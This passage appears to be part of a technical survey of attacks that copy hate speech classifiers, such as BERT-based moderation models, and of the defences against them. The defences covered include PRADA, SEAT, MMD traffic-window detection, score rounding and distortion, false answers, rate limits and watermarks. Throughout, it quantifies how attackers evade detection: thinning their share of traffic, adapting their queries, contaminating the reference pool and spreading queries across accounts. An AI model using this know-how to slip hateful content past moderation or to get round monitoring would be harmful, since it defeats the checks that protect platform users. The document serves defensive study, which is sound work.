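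Paraphrases would be harder to detect than these thinned-out attacks because they resemble each other less. Shen and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure how similar each finished text was to the original, with 1 meaning identical embeddings. The average similarity was 0.54 to 0.59 for paraphrases and 0.79 to 0.92 for attacks that change characters or words. The gap was larger on a measure based on matching words, with 0.36 to 0.40 for paraphrases and 0.87 to 0.95 for the other attacks. Fingerprints made from runs of words would therefore miss most paraphrases.

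An embedding-based detector could accept lower similarity, but at around 0.55 it might also treat unrelated posts about the same group as neighbours. Most of the paraphrases that people checked in HateBench had lost the original's hateful meaning or its target. Paraphrases that keep both may be closer to the original, so a detector might catch them more often than the similarity figures indicate, but the published averages don't separate the two kinds.

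An attacker who tests wordings on a surrogate model leaves even less to detect, because the target receives only one query per text. Chen and colleagues say their approach can't detect such attacks. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a single query has no near-copies.

The store can still limit how often an attacker reuses a successful text. When a reviewer finds or a user reports a hateful post that passed, the operator can keep its fingerprint and hold back later posts whose fingerprints mostly match. This works against a campaign that posts the same message many times with small changes, but the first copy still gets through. To catch the attacker earlier, the operator would have to notice the thousands of queries used to train the surrogate. Those queries can all be different texts, so a search for near-copies may not find them.

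## Detecting query traffic that copies the classifier

Someone copying a classifier has little reason to send near-identical texts, because each one adds almost nothing to the surrogate model's training data. The queries are therefore varied, and each may look like something an ordinary user would send. The overall mix is harder to disguise, because thousands of texts chosen to train a model will usually differ as a group from a normal day's traffic.

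Shen and colleagues advise operators to concentrate on the copying phase, because that is when the attacker sends the most queries. Their own copying queries would have stood out on most platforms, since language models had written all of them and half were hateful. But other attackers have copied classifiers using much more ordinary text.

### Copying with Wikipedia sentences

*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) copied a hate speech classifier by querying it only with sentences from Wikipedia. A language model selected sentences that seemed related to hate speech, and a second step removed those that were too similar to each other. The classifier returned only labels. The copy agreed with it on 75.8% of test texts after 191 queries and on 81.0% after 574. Both were BERT models, which probably helped.

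When the researchers instead chose 191 Wikipedia sentences at random, agreement was 45.2% in nearly all of the ten runs. A surrogate that gave every text the same label would produce this pattern. Random sentences are poor training data because the target gives nearly all of them the same label, by as much as 30 to 1. An attacker with few queries therefore has to select sentences, and a detector can pick up that selection.

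### PRADA and SEAT

The first general detector for copying was PRADA, by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018). They designed it to work with any kind of input but tested it only on image classifiers. PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. For every new query xᵢ, it calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same verdict,

d(xᵢ) = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. The copying attacks known at the time started from a few real images and altered them in steps of a fixed size to make new ones, so many distances were nearly identical. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when values fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the statistic is too low.

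On handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, the threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught that attack but produced many false alarms when a client sent a series of photos of the same sign, as a self-driving car would.

Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and adds dummy queries until the distances fit a bell curve again. They estimated that this takes at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. At Perspective's free limit of one request per second, the copying in HateBench would then take 6 to 18 hours instead of about an hour and a half.

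Attackers can avoid even this overhead by not spacing their queries artificially. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA gives attackers and ordinary users only subtly different scores when the attackers send natural images from another collection. *ES Attack* (2020) generated its images from random noise, and PRADA detected none of the synthetic images among 300,000 queries.

SEAT, by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), uses a trained encoder to find pairs of similar queries and flags accounts that send too many such pairs. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) note in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that, on images, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

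Liu and colleagues then ran both detectors on text, keeping the original methods as far as possible. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%. An alarm from either detector would therefore have been practically useless for distinguishing attackers from ordinary users. An attacker who sends real sentences produces neither the regular spacing that PRADA is designed to detect nor the near-copies that SEAT is designed to detect.

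### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares whole batches of queries and ignores the relations between individual ones. It needs a reference pool of past queries that the operator believes nobody sent to copy the model. On a moderation service, this pool would include hateful posts too.

The detector works in five steps.

1. A small language model turns each incoming query into an embedding.
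2. The detector collects 1,500 queries into a traffic window.
3. It draws 20 random batches of 1,500 queries from the reference pool.
4. It measures how much the window differs from each batch and averages the 20 results.
5. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The measure in step 4 is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a reference batch X and a window Y, its square is

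MMD² = mean k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 · mean k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The function k gives the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of σ, so that no single choice matters too much. The first two means leave out the comparison of a query with itself.

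MMD² is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are instead 0.50 within the reference batch, 0.54 within the window and 0.49 between them, the result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.06.

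Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference pool and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting values. The operator therefore needs no examples of attacks.

In the tests, this rule flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows, rather than the expected 5%, because of the averaging in step 4. The threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary a lot by chance, while an incoming window's score is an average of 20 and varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false positive rate was 5.3%, and five batches were enough to lower it to 0.3%.

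### Fourteen tests

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack queries and ordinary queries, running each test three times with different random choices. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying language models or text classifiers, including MeaeQ. The ordinary queries came from collections of film reviews, news, questions, medical chats and, in one pair, hate speech.

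Detection depended mainly on the share of attack queries in the window. The detector caught 59.0% of windows with 5% attack queries, 93.7% of those with 10%, and all of those with 25% or more.

The formula explains why detection falls so steeply. If a share ρ of the window consists of attack queries, then on average

MMD² = ρ² · D,

where D is the value for a window that contains nothing else. At 25% the signal is a sixteenth of D, at 10% a hundredth, and at 5% only a four-hundredth. The detector has to distinguish this signal from random variation, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries n in the window. What counts is therefore nρ². In tests on five of the pairs, detection rose in the order that this quantity predicts.

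| Queries in the window | Attack share | nρ² | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

An attacker who halves the share of attack queries thus forces the operator to use windows about four times as large.

D, which depends on how closely the attacker's texts resemble ordinary traffic, matters just as much. With 5% attack queries, the detector caught every window when the attacker wrapped each query in the same template. It caught only 4.0% of windows when the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences to models that normally answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The 59.0% average includes both extremes, so the detection rate on a particular service could be much higher or lower.

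### Results on hate speech

For the hate speech pair, the attack queries were Wikipedia sentences that the MeaeQ method selected. Liu and colleagues compared their detector with several others, which they adapted to use the same embeddings and windows and to set thresholds from harmless traffic. They also made the adapted detectors raise an alarm when a score is unusually high or low, because text attacks sometimes push the score in the opposite direction from image attacks. This last change raised SEAT's average detection rate across all pairs from 33.9% to 78.2%.

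| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 5.3% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 5.3% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 100% |

On this pair, MMD did clearly worse than Mahalanobis distance, an older measure. For each window, the detector averages the queries' Mahalanobis distances from the centre of the harmless embeddings. This measure gives more weight to deviations in directions where harmless queries hardly vary, and Wikipedia sentences probably differ from posts in those directions.

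Liu and colleagues still prefer MMD, because Mahalanobis distance flagged 14.2% of harmless windows on average across the fourteen pairs. Most of these false alarms came from a few pairs. On medical questions the false positive rate was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over the three runs. These figures would result if the detector flagged every harmless window in one run and none in the other two. An operator who tested the detector on set-aside traffic would notice such a failure before switching it on. Both measures use the same embeddings, so it makes sense to try both on the service's own posts.

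The false positive rate of zero is also uncertain. It comes from 150 harmless windows for this pair, so the true rate could be as high as 2% even if the windows were independent. It's also unclear which posts the windows contained. Dai and colleagues used a hate speech collection with 1,914 training texts, while Liu and colleagues cite a different collection, of tweets. If Liu and colleagues actually used Dai's smaller collection, the fifth they set aside for testing would hold far fewer than 1,500 texts, and every harmless window would have contained largely the same texts.

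The more serious limitation is that the attacker sent encyclopedia prose to a classifier that normally receives posts. Someone who copied the classifier with public posts from a similar platform would be much harder to detect, perhaps as hard as in the pairs where both sides drew on Wikipedia. Such an attacker would still want more hateful posts than a random sample contains, but nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting shift in the mix would be large enough to detect.

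### Attackers who know about the test

Liu and colleagues tested their detector against two attackers who adapted to it. The target was a classifier that labels sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. Both attackers began with the MeaeQ method. One added a penalty for queries that raised the MMD, and the other preferred queries close to harmless traffic.

| Attacker | Detected at 5% attack queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with the target |
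|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 84.0% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| Penalty for a high MMD | 70.0% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Queries close to harmless traffic | 78.0% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

Neither attacker gained much. When attack queries made up 10% or more of the traffic, the detector still caught every window. At 5%, the detection rate fell from 84% to 78%. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in the main tests, that is a difference of three windows and could easily be chance. The copies also got worse, losing seven to eight percentage points of agreement with the classifier. If the classifier has two roughly equal classes, so that guessing gives 50% agreement, this loss is more than a quarter of the copies' agreement above chance.

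Liu and colleagues describe this test as representative, not exhaustive, and say that stronger attackers could draw on larger collections of queries or paraphrase them to resemble ordinary traffic. An attacker limited to Wikipedia has few sentences that are both useful for training and similar to film reviews, which may explain why avoiding detection reduced the copy's agreement with the target so much. An attacker copying a hate speech classifier can choose from millions of public posts. The study also doesn't measure how the lower agreement would affect attempts to get text past the target. In HateBench, most texts prepared on much closer copies still failed against the target, so a weaker copy might well be of little use.

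The easiest way for an attacker to adapt is to send queries more slowly. An attacker who accounts for 2% of the traffic instead of 5% reduces nρ² from 3.75 to 0.6 without having to change any queries.

### Attack queries in the reference pool

The detector's threshold and comparisons both depend on a reference pool free of attack queries. To test the effect of contamination, Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the pool and set the threshold again.

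| Attack queries in the pool | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These numbers look erratic but follow a simple rule. If a share c of the pool consists of attack queries of the same kind, the average signal becomes

MMD² = (ρ − c)² · D.

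The detector responds to the difference between window and pool, whichever of the two contains more attack queries. When both contain 5% attack queries, the difference is zero and detection falls to 0.3%. When only one of them does, the difference is equally large either way, so the detector flags harmless windows against a contaminated pool about as often (62.7%) as attacked windows against a clean pool (59.7%).

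Heavy contamination of the pool is easy to notice because the operator gets alarms for most harmless windows. Light contamination is harder to notice because, with 1% attack queries in the pool, the false positive rate stays the same while detection at 5% falls by almost half. In a pool of 100,000 queries, 1% is 1,000 queries, which a single attacker could send while the operator is collecting the pool. Someone could also contaminate the pool on purpose, so that false alarms make the operator switch the detector off.

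Liu and colleagues recommend starting the reference pool with queries whose origin the operator trusts and controlling what is added later. A moderation service might start with posts from long-standing accounts, but it would have to update the pool as what people post changes. After an election or a terrorist attack, windows of harmless queries may differ from last month's posts more than a window containing a model stealer's queries would. The tests drew reference pools and harmless windows from the same collections, so the 0.3% false alarm rate doesn't account for this drift, and the rate on live traffic will probably be higher.

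### An attacker who needs 5,800 queries

If an attacker sends the roughly 5,800 queries used in HateBench and keeps them at 5% of the traffic, each window of 1,500 queries contains 75 of them, and the copying spans about 78 windows. If the detector has a 59% chance of flagging each window, independently, the operator would expect about 46 alarms and would be almost certain to get at least one. Even at the 4% detection rate of the hardest pairs, the chance of at least one alarm would be 96%.

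Repeated chances thus favour the defender, but the windows aren't independent, because the detector compares all of them with the same pool and threshold. If the threshold is too high, the attacker benefits every time. The effect was large on hate speech, where the detection rate averaged 54%. With 50 windows per run, chance alone would give a standard deviation between runs of about 7 points, but the actual figure was 21.6. In the hardest pairs, the published mean and spread fit runs with detection rates of 0%, 2% and 10%. An attacker facing the detector from the first of those runs could easily have finished without setting off an alarm.

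A detector is also less useful if most of its alarms are false. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, 10,000 harmless windows produce about 30 false alarms. If one attacker is active in another 78 windows and sets off 46 alarms, about 61% of all alarms are real. At the 4% detection rate, only three alarms would be real, or 9% of the total. With the 14.2% false positive rate of Mahalanobis distance, the operator would have to check 1,420 false alarms instead of 30.

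Timing helps to separate false alarms from real attacks. Thirty false alarms in 10,000 windows are on average more than 300 windows apart, and if they occur at random, a given stretch of 78 windows has only about a 2% chance of containing two or more. The operator could therefore ignore a single alarm and investigate when a second follows soon after. Another reason to wait is that an alarm doesn't identify the attacker. A window with 75 attack queries has 1,425 others, and the operator has to find out which accounts caused the shift, for example by removing one group of accounts at a time and computing the MMD again. The full process took about 1.3 seconds per window in the published timing, so repeating it is practical. Liu and colleagues advise having a person review the case before anyone loses access.

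### Which queries to put in a window

The calculation above assumes a small service, where the attacker's 5,800 queries make up about 5% of the 117,000 queries in the 78 windows. On a platform with a million posts a day, 5,800 queries sent within a day would be 0.58% of the traffic. The signal would be about 74 times weaker than at 5%, and a detector that monitors the whole platform's traffic would almost certainly miss it.

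A large platform therefore has to divide its traffic first. If it builds a separate window for each account, an attacker with one account fills the first window with nothing but attack queries. The detector caught every such window in the tests, so it would raise the alarm after 1,500 queries, about a quarter of the way through the attack. An attacker with 100 accounts would send only 58 queries from each, too few to fill a window, so the operator would have to group accounts that might belong together, such as those created on the same day or using the same network. A public moderation API would naturally divide traffic by developer account, but a website that sends all its users' posts through one account may have quite unusual traffic. That traffic would need to be compared with a reference pool drawn from the website's own past queries.

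Small query windows for single accounts and large ones for shared traffic catch different attackers, and an operator could run both with little extra overhead. In a window of 100 queries, detection stayed near 100% when the attacker sent all of them, but fell almost to zero when the attacker sent only 5 or 10.

### An attacker who needs 100 queries

An attacker who settles for a surrogate trained on 100 queries may finish within one window, which gives the operator only one chance to detect the attack. If all 100 queries fall into the same shared window of 1,500, they make up 6.7% of it, so the chance of detection is probably between the 59.0% measured at 5% and the 93.7% measured at 10%. If they are spread over ten windows, they make up less than 1% of each and are practically undetectable. PRADA wouldn't have started its test, because it needs more than 100 distances first.

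Monitoring each account over a 100-query window would probably catch an attacker who uses a single account, but only when the attacker receives the last answer. The operator could still close the account or review its later posts more strictly, but the attacker would keep the surrogate model.

How much this matters depends on how well such a small copy works. The TweetHate result may overstate how well it does, and Becker and colleagues found that surrogates trained on few queries did much worse against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against TweetHate or Perspective. The 191 queries in the study by Dai and colleagues would also fit easily into a single window. An operator facing attackers this quick has to make each answer less useful for training, for instance by withholding scores or falsifying some of them.

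## Limiting what each answer reveals

An operator can make answers less useful to someone copying the classifier by rounding the scores, withholding them, distorting them or answering some queries falsely. Each of these generally harms honest users more than the one before. Rate limits, fees and watermarks leave most answers unchanged, but they also have drawbacks.

### Weighing the copier's loss against the users'

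In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) define the trade-off formally. Let f* be the classifier, xᵢ a query and ỹᵢ the answer after a defence M has altered it. The loss to honest users is the average difference between the true answers and the altered ones,

u(M) = E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ(f*(xᵢ), ỹᵢ) ],

where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. The attacker trains a copy f̂ on n altered answers. The privacy level of the defence is the copy's expected error,

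PL(M) = inf over attacks of sup over f* of E[ ℓ(f*, f̂) ],

so it assumes the best attack from a given set, judged on the classifier that this attack copies worst. The operator wants the highest PL(M) among the defences whose u(M) stays within a budget. If ℓ counts wrong verdicts, a defence that falsifies 2% of honest users' verdicts and leaves the best copy wrong on 10% of texts has u = 0.02 and PL = 0.10.

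*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) gives two simulated cases that show how much the design of a defense matters. In one, users got wrong verdicts 14% of the time, while the copy was wrong only 8% of the time. In the other, the figures were 2% for users and 10% for the copy.

### Rounded scores and bare verdicts

Rounding scores inconveniences users least. If deleting a word lowers a score from 0.93 to 0.91, an attacker who sees only one decimal gets 0.9 both times and can't tell that the word mattered. This slows a direct search such as TextFooler, though an attacker can still learn from larger changes. Rounding does little to prevent copying of the classifier, because errors of at most 0.05 largely average out over the thousands of texts used to train the copy.

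Returning only the label, without a score, is the most extreme form of rounding, but it barely hinders a patient attacker. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied BERT models using queries built from Wikipedia text, once with full scores and once with labels alone.

| Task | Queries | Copy's accuracy: scores / verdicts | Agreement: scores / verdicts |
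|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of film reviews | 67,349 | 91.4% / 91.3% | 94.9% / 94.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 77.8% / 77.1% | 82.2% / 80.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 66.8% / 66.0% | 72.5% / 73.0% |

They conclude that hiding the scores is not a viable defence. However, these are large numbers of queries, and scores may matter more to an attacker who can send only a few hundred. Even then, labels alone are useful, since Dai and colleagues' copy of a hate speech classifier reached 75.8% agreement from 191 of them.

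Withholding scores made a bigger difference on images. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that reaching 78% agreement on a collection of small photographs took 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with verdicts alone. One likely reason is that the photo classifier has ten classes, so its scores contain nine independent numbers, while a hatefulness score is a single number. Another is that text attackers usually start from a pretrained language model, which already encodes much of what the copy needs.

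When an API returns only verdicts, honest customers such as websites can no longer choose their own thresholds or show their moderators the worst posts first. People who post on a platform lose nothing, because they only see whether a post stays up. The platform can't reveal less than that. Leaving a removed post visible to its author would hide the verdict only until the author checked from a second account.

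Returning only a verdict, without a score, also makes copying the classifier more attractive. The attacker no longer has the classifier's scores to guide a direct search for text that evades it, but a surrogate model provides scores for any text, as often as needed.

### Noise in the scores

An operator who wants to keep returning scores can distort them without changing the verdict. Lee and colleagues replace each class's score y with

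ŷ = α · [ y − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) − ½ ) ],

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), s⁻¹ is its inverse, β and γ control the distortion, and α makes the scores add up to 1. With two classes, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.66. The attacker can't tell which of the two lies behind an answer of about 0.66, and a copy trained on such answers learns the wrong lesson about confident cases.

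The distortion misleads honest users in the same way. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.70, so a moderator who sorts posts by score would see that post before one that originally scored 0.99. The distortion also preserves the classifier's verdict only at a threshold of 0.5, so a website that removes posts at 0.7 would keep the post that originally scored 0.99.

Most of the tests used images, but in one that used film reviews, the defence cut the copy's agreement with the classifier from 84% to 60% without changing any verdicts. Lee and colleagues then used the small photographs to test attackers who knew about the defence. When attackers used the same formula in their copies or tried to invert it, the copies agreed with the classifier at most 22% of the time. An attacker who ignored the scores and used only the verdicts reached 78%, compared with 82% for a copy of the undefended model.

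Lee and colleagues describe the defence as a way of forcing attackers to discard the scores, so at best it works as well as withholding them. In experiments on images, Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that the defence only marginally improved security once the attacker kept just the top class (*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, 2019).

Random noise is weaker still, because training averages it out. If the operator flips 10% of verdicts at random, about 90 of every 100 similar texts still get the right verdict, and the copy learns the majority verdict. For classifiers with a straight boundary, Wang and colleagues prove that the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, with or without flips, as long as the operator flips fewer than half of the verdicts. The attacker may need several times as many queries, but honest users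 get a wrong verdict one time in ten.

Confining the flips to borderline texts has limited benefit. If 10% of posts are borderline and the operator decides those by coin toss, users get wrong verdicts on 5% of posts. Xian and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the copy is also wrong on 5% of posts on average, so users lose as much accuracy as the copier.

Later attackers have also tried to remove noise before training. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack that averages the answers to several altered versions of each input, and *QUEEN* (2024) names two methods, D-DAE and pBayes, that try to reconstruct the clean scores.

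### The hate speech case study

The most relevant experiment here is by Wang and colleagues, who tested several of these defences on a hate speech classifier. They trained the classifier on 159,566 sentences from Wikipedia discussion pages, each labelled normal or toxic. The attacker's copy used a ready-made sentence-embedding model followed by a small neural network. They trained it on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 queries, taken from either the same Wikipedia collection or a collection of hateful and offensive tweets.

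Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, the attacker would pay about $10 for 90% of the original's performance, or about $50 when querying with tweets. Labelling the training data at the same price would have cost over $1,000. Wang and colleagues compare the copy's accuracy with that of a coin toss, which is a weak baseline because a classifier that never flagged anything might also have scored well if most of the test comments were harmless.

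They measured the copy's accuracy and F1-score at different levels of loss to users, averaging ten runs for each of four defences:

- **Random shuffle** swaps the scores for "normal" and "toxic" in a random share of answers. The attacker still built a good copy, much as if there were no defence.
- **Deceptive perturbation**, the method of Lee and colleagues, did no better.
- **Adaptive misinformation**, the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, had a limited effect. It did worst when the queries came from the classifier's own kind of data or when there were many of them.
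- **Misleading shift**, Wang and colleagues' own method, brought the copy's F1-score close to zero at every level of loss to users.

Misleading shift finds the verdict that is most common among the queries and moves every score towards it. If most queries are harmless, a hatefulness score s becomes

s′ = s / ( s + (1 − s) · e^δ ),

where δ sets the strength. With δ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.55 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.35. The copy learns these low scores and calls almost everything harmless.

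But this formula keeps all texts in the same order. With δ = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, it gives the same verdicts as the original scores with a threshold of 0.88. An attacker who suspects a shift can therefore label a few dozen texts by hand and lower the copy's threshold until its verdicts look right. Wang and colleagues don't describe such an attacker in the case study. Accuracy and F1 both depend on the threshold, so they don't measure whether the copy still ranks texts correctly.

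The privacy level is also the wrong measure for evasion, because it compares the copy with the hidden classifier f*. That comparison matters to a company whose rivals want an equally good product, but someone trying to get a post past a platform needs to predict the verdict the platform will act on. If the platform acts on shifted scores, a copy that has learned the shift accurately lets the attacker predict those verdicts.

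Acting on shifted scores would also hurt moderation directly. Most posts on an ordinary website are harmless, so the shift would let hateful posts through, just as raising the threshold would. Someone could make this worse by sending many harmless posts along with a hateful one.

### Misleading answers to odd queries

A more selective approach gives false answers only to queries that look unlike normal ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi treat a query as odd when the classifier is unsure of it. They train a second model f̂ to be wrong on purpose, and mix its answer with the real one:

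y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

Here y_max is the highest class score, τ is the confidence threshold and ν = 1,000. With ν that large, the formula works almost like a switch. A query whose highest score is 0.01 above the threshold gets the real answer, and one whose highest score is 0.01 below it gets the false one.

They tested the method only on images. On a collection of flower photographs, the copy's accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that distorts all answers. Both defences were at settings that gave honest users about 91% accuracy, down from 98.2% without a defence. *D-ADD* reports less consistent results for the same method under a standard attack. The copy's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 27.2% on the flowers, but only from 87.1% to 77.2% on small photographs in ten classes, and it didn't fall at all on a similar collection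 with 100 classes.

In a hate speech classifier with two classes and τ = 0.9, every post that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would get a deliberately false answer. These are the posts with implied hate, reclaimed slurs or unfamiliar slang, where moderators most need a good answer. But an attacker's Wikipedia sentences would probably score below 0.1 and get true answers.

Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss attackers who know about the defence, but they don't test it against any. Such an attacker might keep only confident answers, since those are probably true. They argue that this attacker would need many more queries to copy the model, because few would get true answers, and that the operator could make the false answers look equally confident. This argument assumes that the attacker lacks realistic queries. Public posts provide such queries for hate speech, and the case study shows that the defence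 has little effect when queries resemble the training data.

Krishna and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to tell real queries from fake ones, and returned random answers to the fakes. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it classified 99.3% of queries correctly when the fakes were built from Wikipedia text, 99.1% when they were random words, and 87.4% when they were real queries with the words shuffled. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers could design fakes that fool it, and that it works only when attackers can't easily collect real queries. Attackers can easily collect real queries for a hate speech classifier.

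Krishna and colleagues also tried a question-answering model that could mark a question as unanswerable. It did so for 78.6% of Wikipedia queries, and the resulting copy scored 64.3, compared with 80.4 for the original. They point out that an attacker can discard the unanswered queries, so this slows copying more than it prevents it.

*D-ADD* checks for suspicious accounts instead of suspicious single queries, and gives those accounts random answers. In tests on image classifiers, most of the resulting copies did little better than guessing. When an attacker mixed 5,000 genuine images into the queries, the copy reached 27.5% accuracy, worse than the 70.5% from training on the genuine images alone. *D-ADD* acknowledges that attackers could spread their queries over many accounts, and its tests assume that genuine images are scarce.

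In moderation, a false answer also harms people, because it either leaves a hateful post up or removes an innocent one. If a platform receives a million harmless posts a day and wrongly treats 1% as odd, it gives 10,000 of them misleading verdicts. False answers from an API do the same harm when a website acts on them. Holding an odd post for a human reviewer is safer, because it denies an attacker a quick answer and only delays an honest user.

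### Rate limits and prices

Charging for queries hardly deters copying, because copying a classifier takes so few of them. Lee and colleagues put the price of image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries. At those rates, the 5,800 queries in HateBench would cost $6 to $58. Even if a defence made the attacker send four times as many, the bill would be at most $232. Krishna and colleagues estimate that their most expensive attack, with several hundred thousand queries, cost around $500. A price high enough to stop an attacker would drive away customers first, because a website with a million posts a day would already pay $1,000 to $10,000 a day at Lee and colleagues' rates.

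A per-second limit, like Perspective's, delays copying by hours. A daily limit on each account is stricter and barely affects ordinary people. If a platform allows 50 posts a day, sending 5,800 queries takes 116 days from one account but only one day from 116 accounts.

Penalties for flagged posts also make it harder to copy a classifier. About half of the texts in HateBench were hateful, so an attacker using them on a platform that suspends accounts after five removals would lose about 580 accounts. Training a copy on 100 queries would lose only ten. Using Wikipedia sentences would lose even fewer, because a platform would remove few of them, but the attacker needs some flagged texts to learn from.

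These limits protect a platform only if the same classifier isn't available elsewhere. If the vendor sells it through a public API, the attacker can copy it there without losing any accounts.

### Marking the model to recognise a copy

The remaining option is to try to prove afterwards that someone copied the classifier. In watermarking, the operator gives wrong answers to a tiny random share of queries and keeps a list of those queries and answers. A copy trained on the answers memorises some of the wrong ones. If a suspected copy later repeats the same rare mistakes, it probably learned them from the original.

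Krishna and colleagues marked 0.1% of the queries on the sentence-pair task, or about 390 texts. After three passes through the training data, the copy gave the planted wrong answer on 52.8% of them, compared with 2.8% for a copy without marks. After ten passes, the figure was 87.2%. The marks lowered the copy's accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the attacker would hardly notice them.

Deliberately wrong answers, or marks, are less useful for identifying a copy trained on few queries. If the classifier marks one text in 1,000, then 5,800 queries would include about six marked texts. A copy that repeated three of those six mistakes would be weak evidence, because an unrelated classifier that errs on 10% of texts would repeat at least three about 1.6% of the time. With only 100 queries, there is a 90% chance that the copy's training data would include no marked texts at all. Each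 mark on a platform is also a wrong decision about someone's post, so a platform with a million posts a day would make 1,000 of these errors daily.

Krishna and colleagues list several ways to remove ownership marks. The attacker can train with a method that limits memorisation, train the copy further on different queries, or have it answer randomly on any text that was among the original queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests ownership marks in language models against attackers who paraphrase the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. Paraphrasing and translation have no direct counterpart for a classifier that answers with a number, so results from language models may not apply.

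Watermarks can help a company prove that a rival is selling a copy of its classifier, but the company must query the copy to check for them. Someone who builds a copy to evade moderation has no reason to let anyone else use it, and the platform receives only the finished posts.
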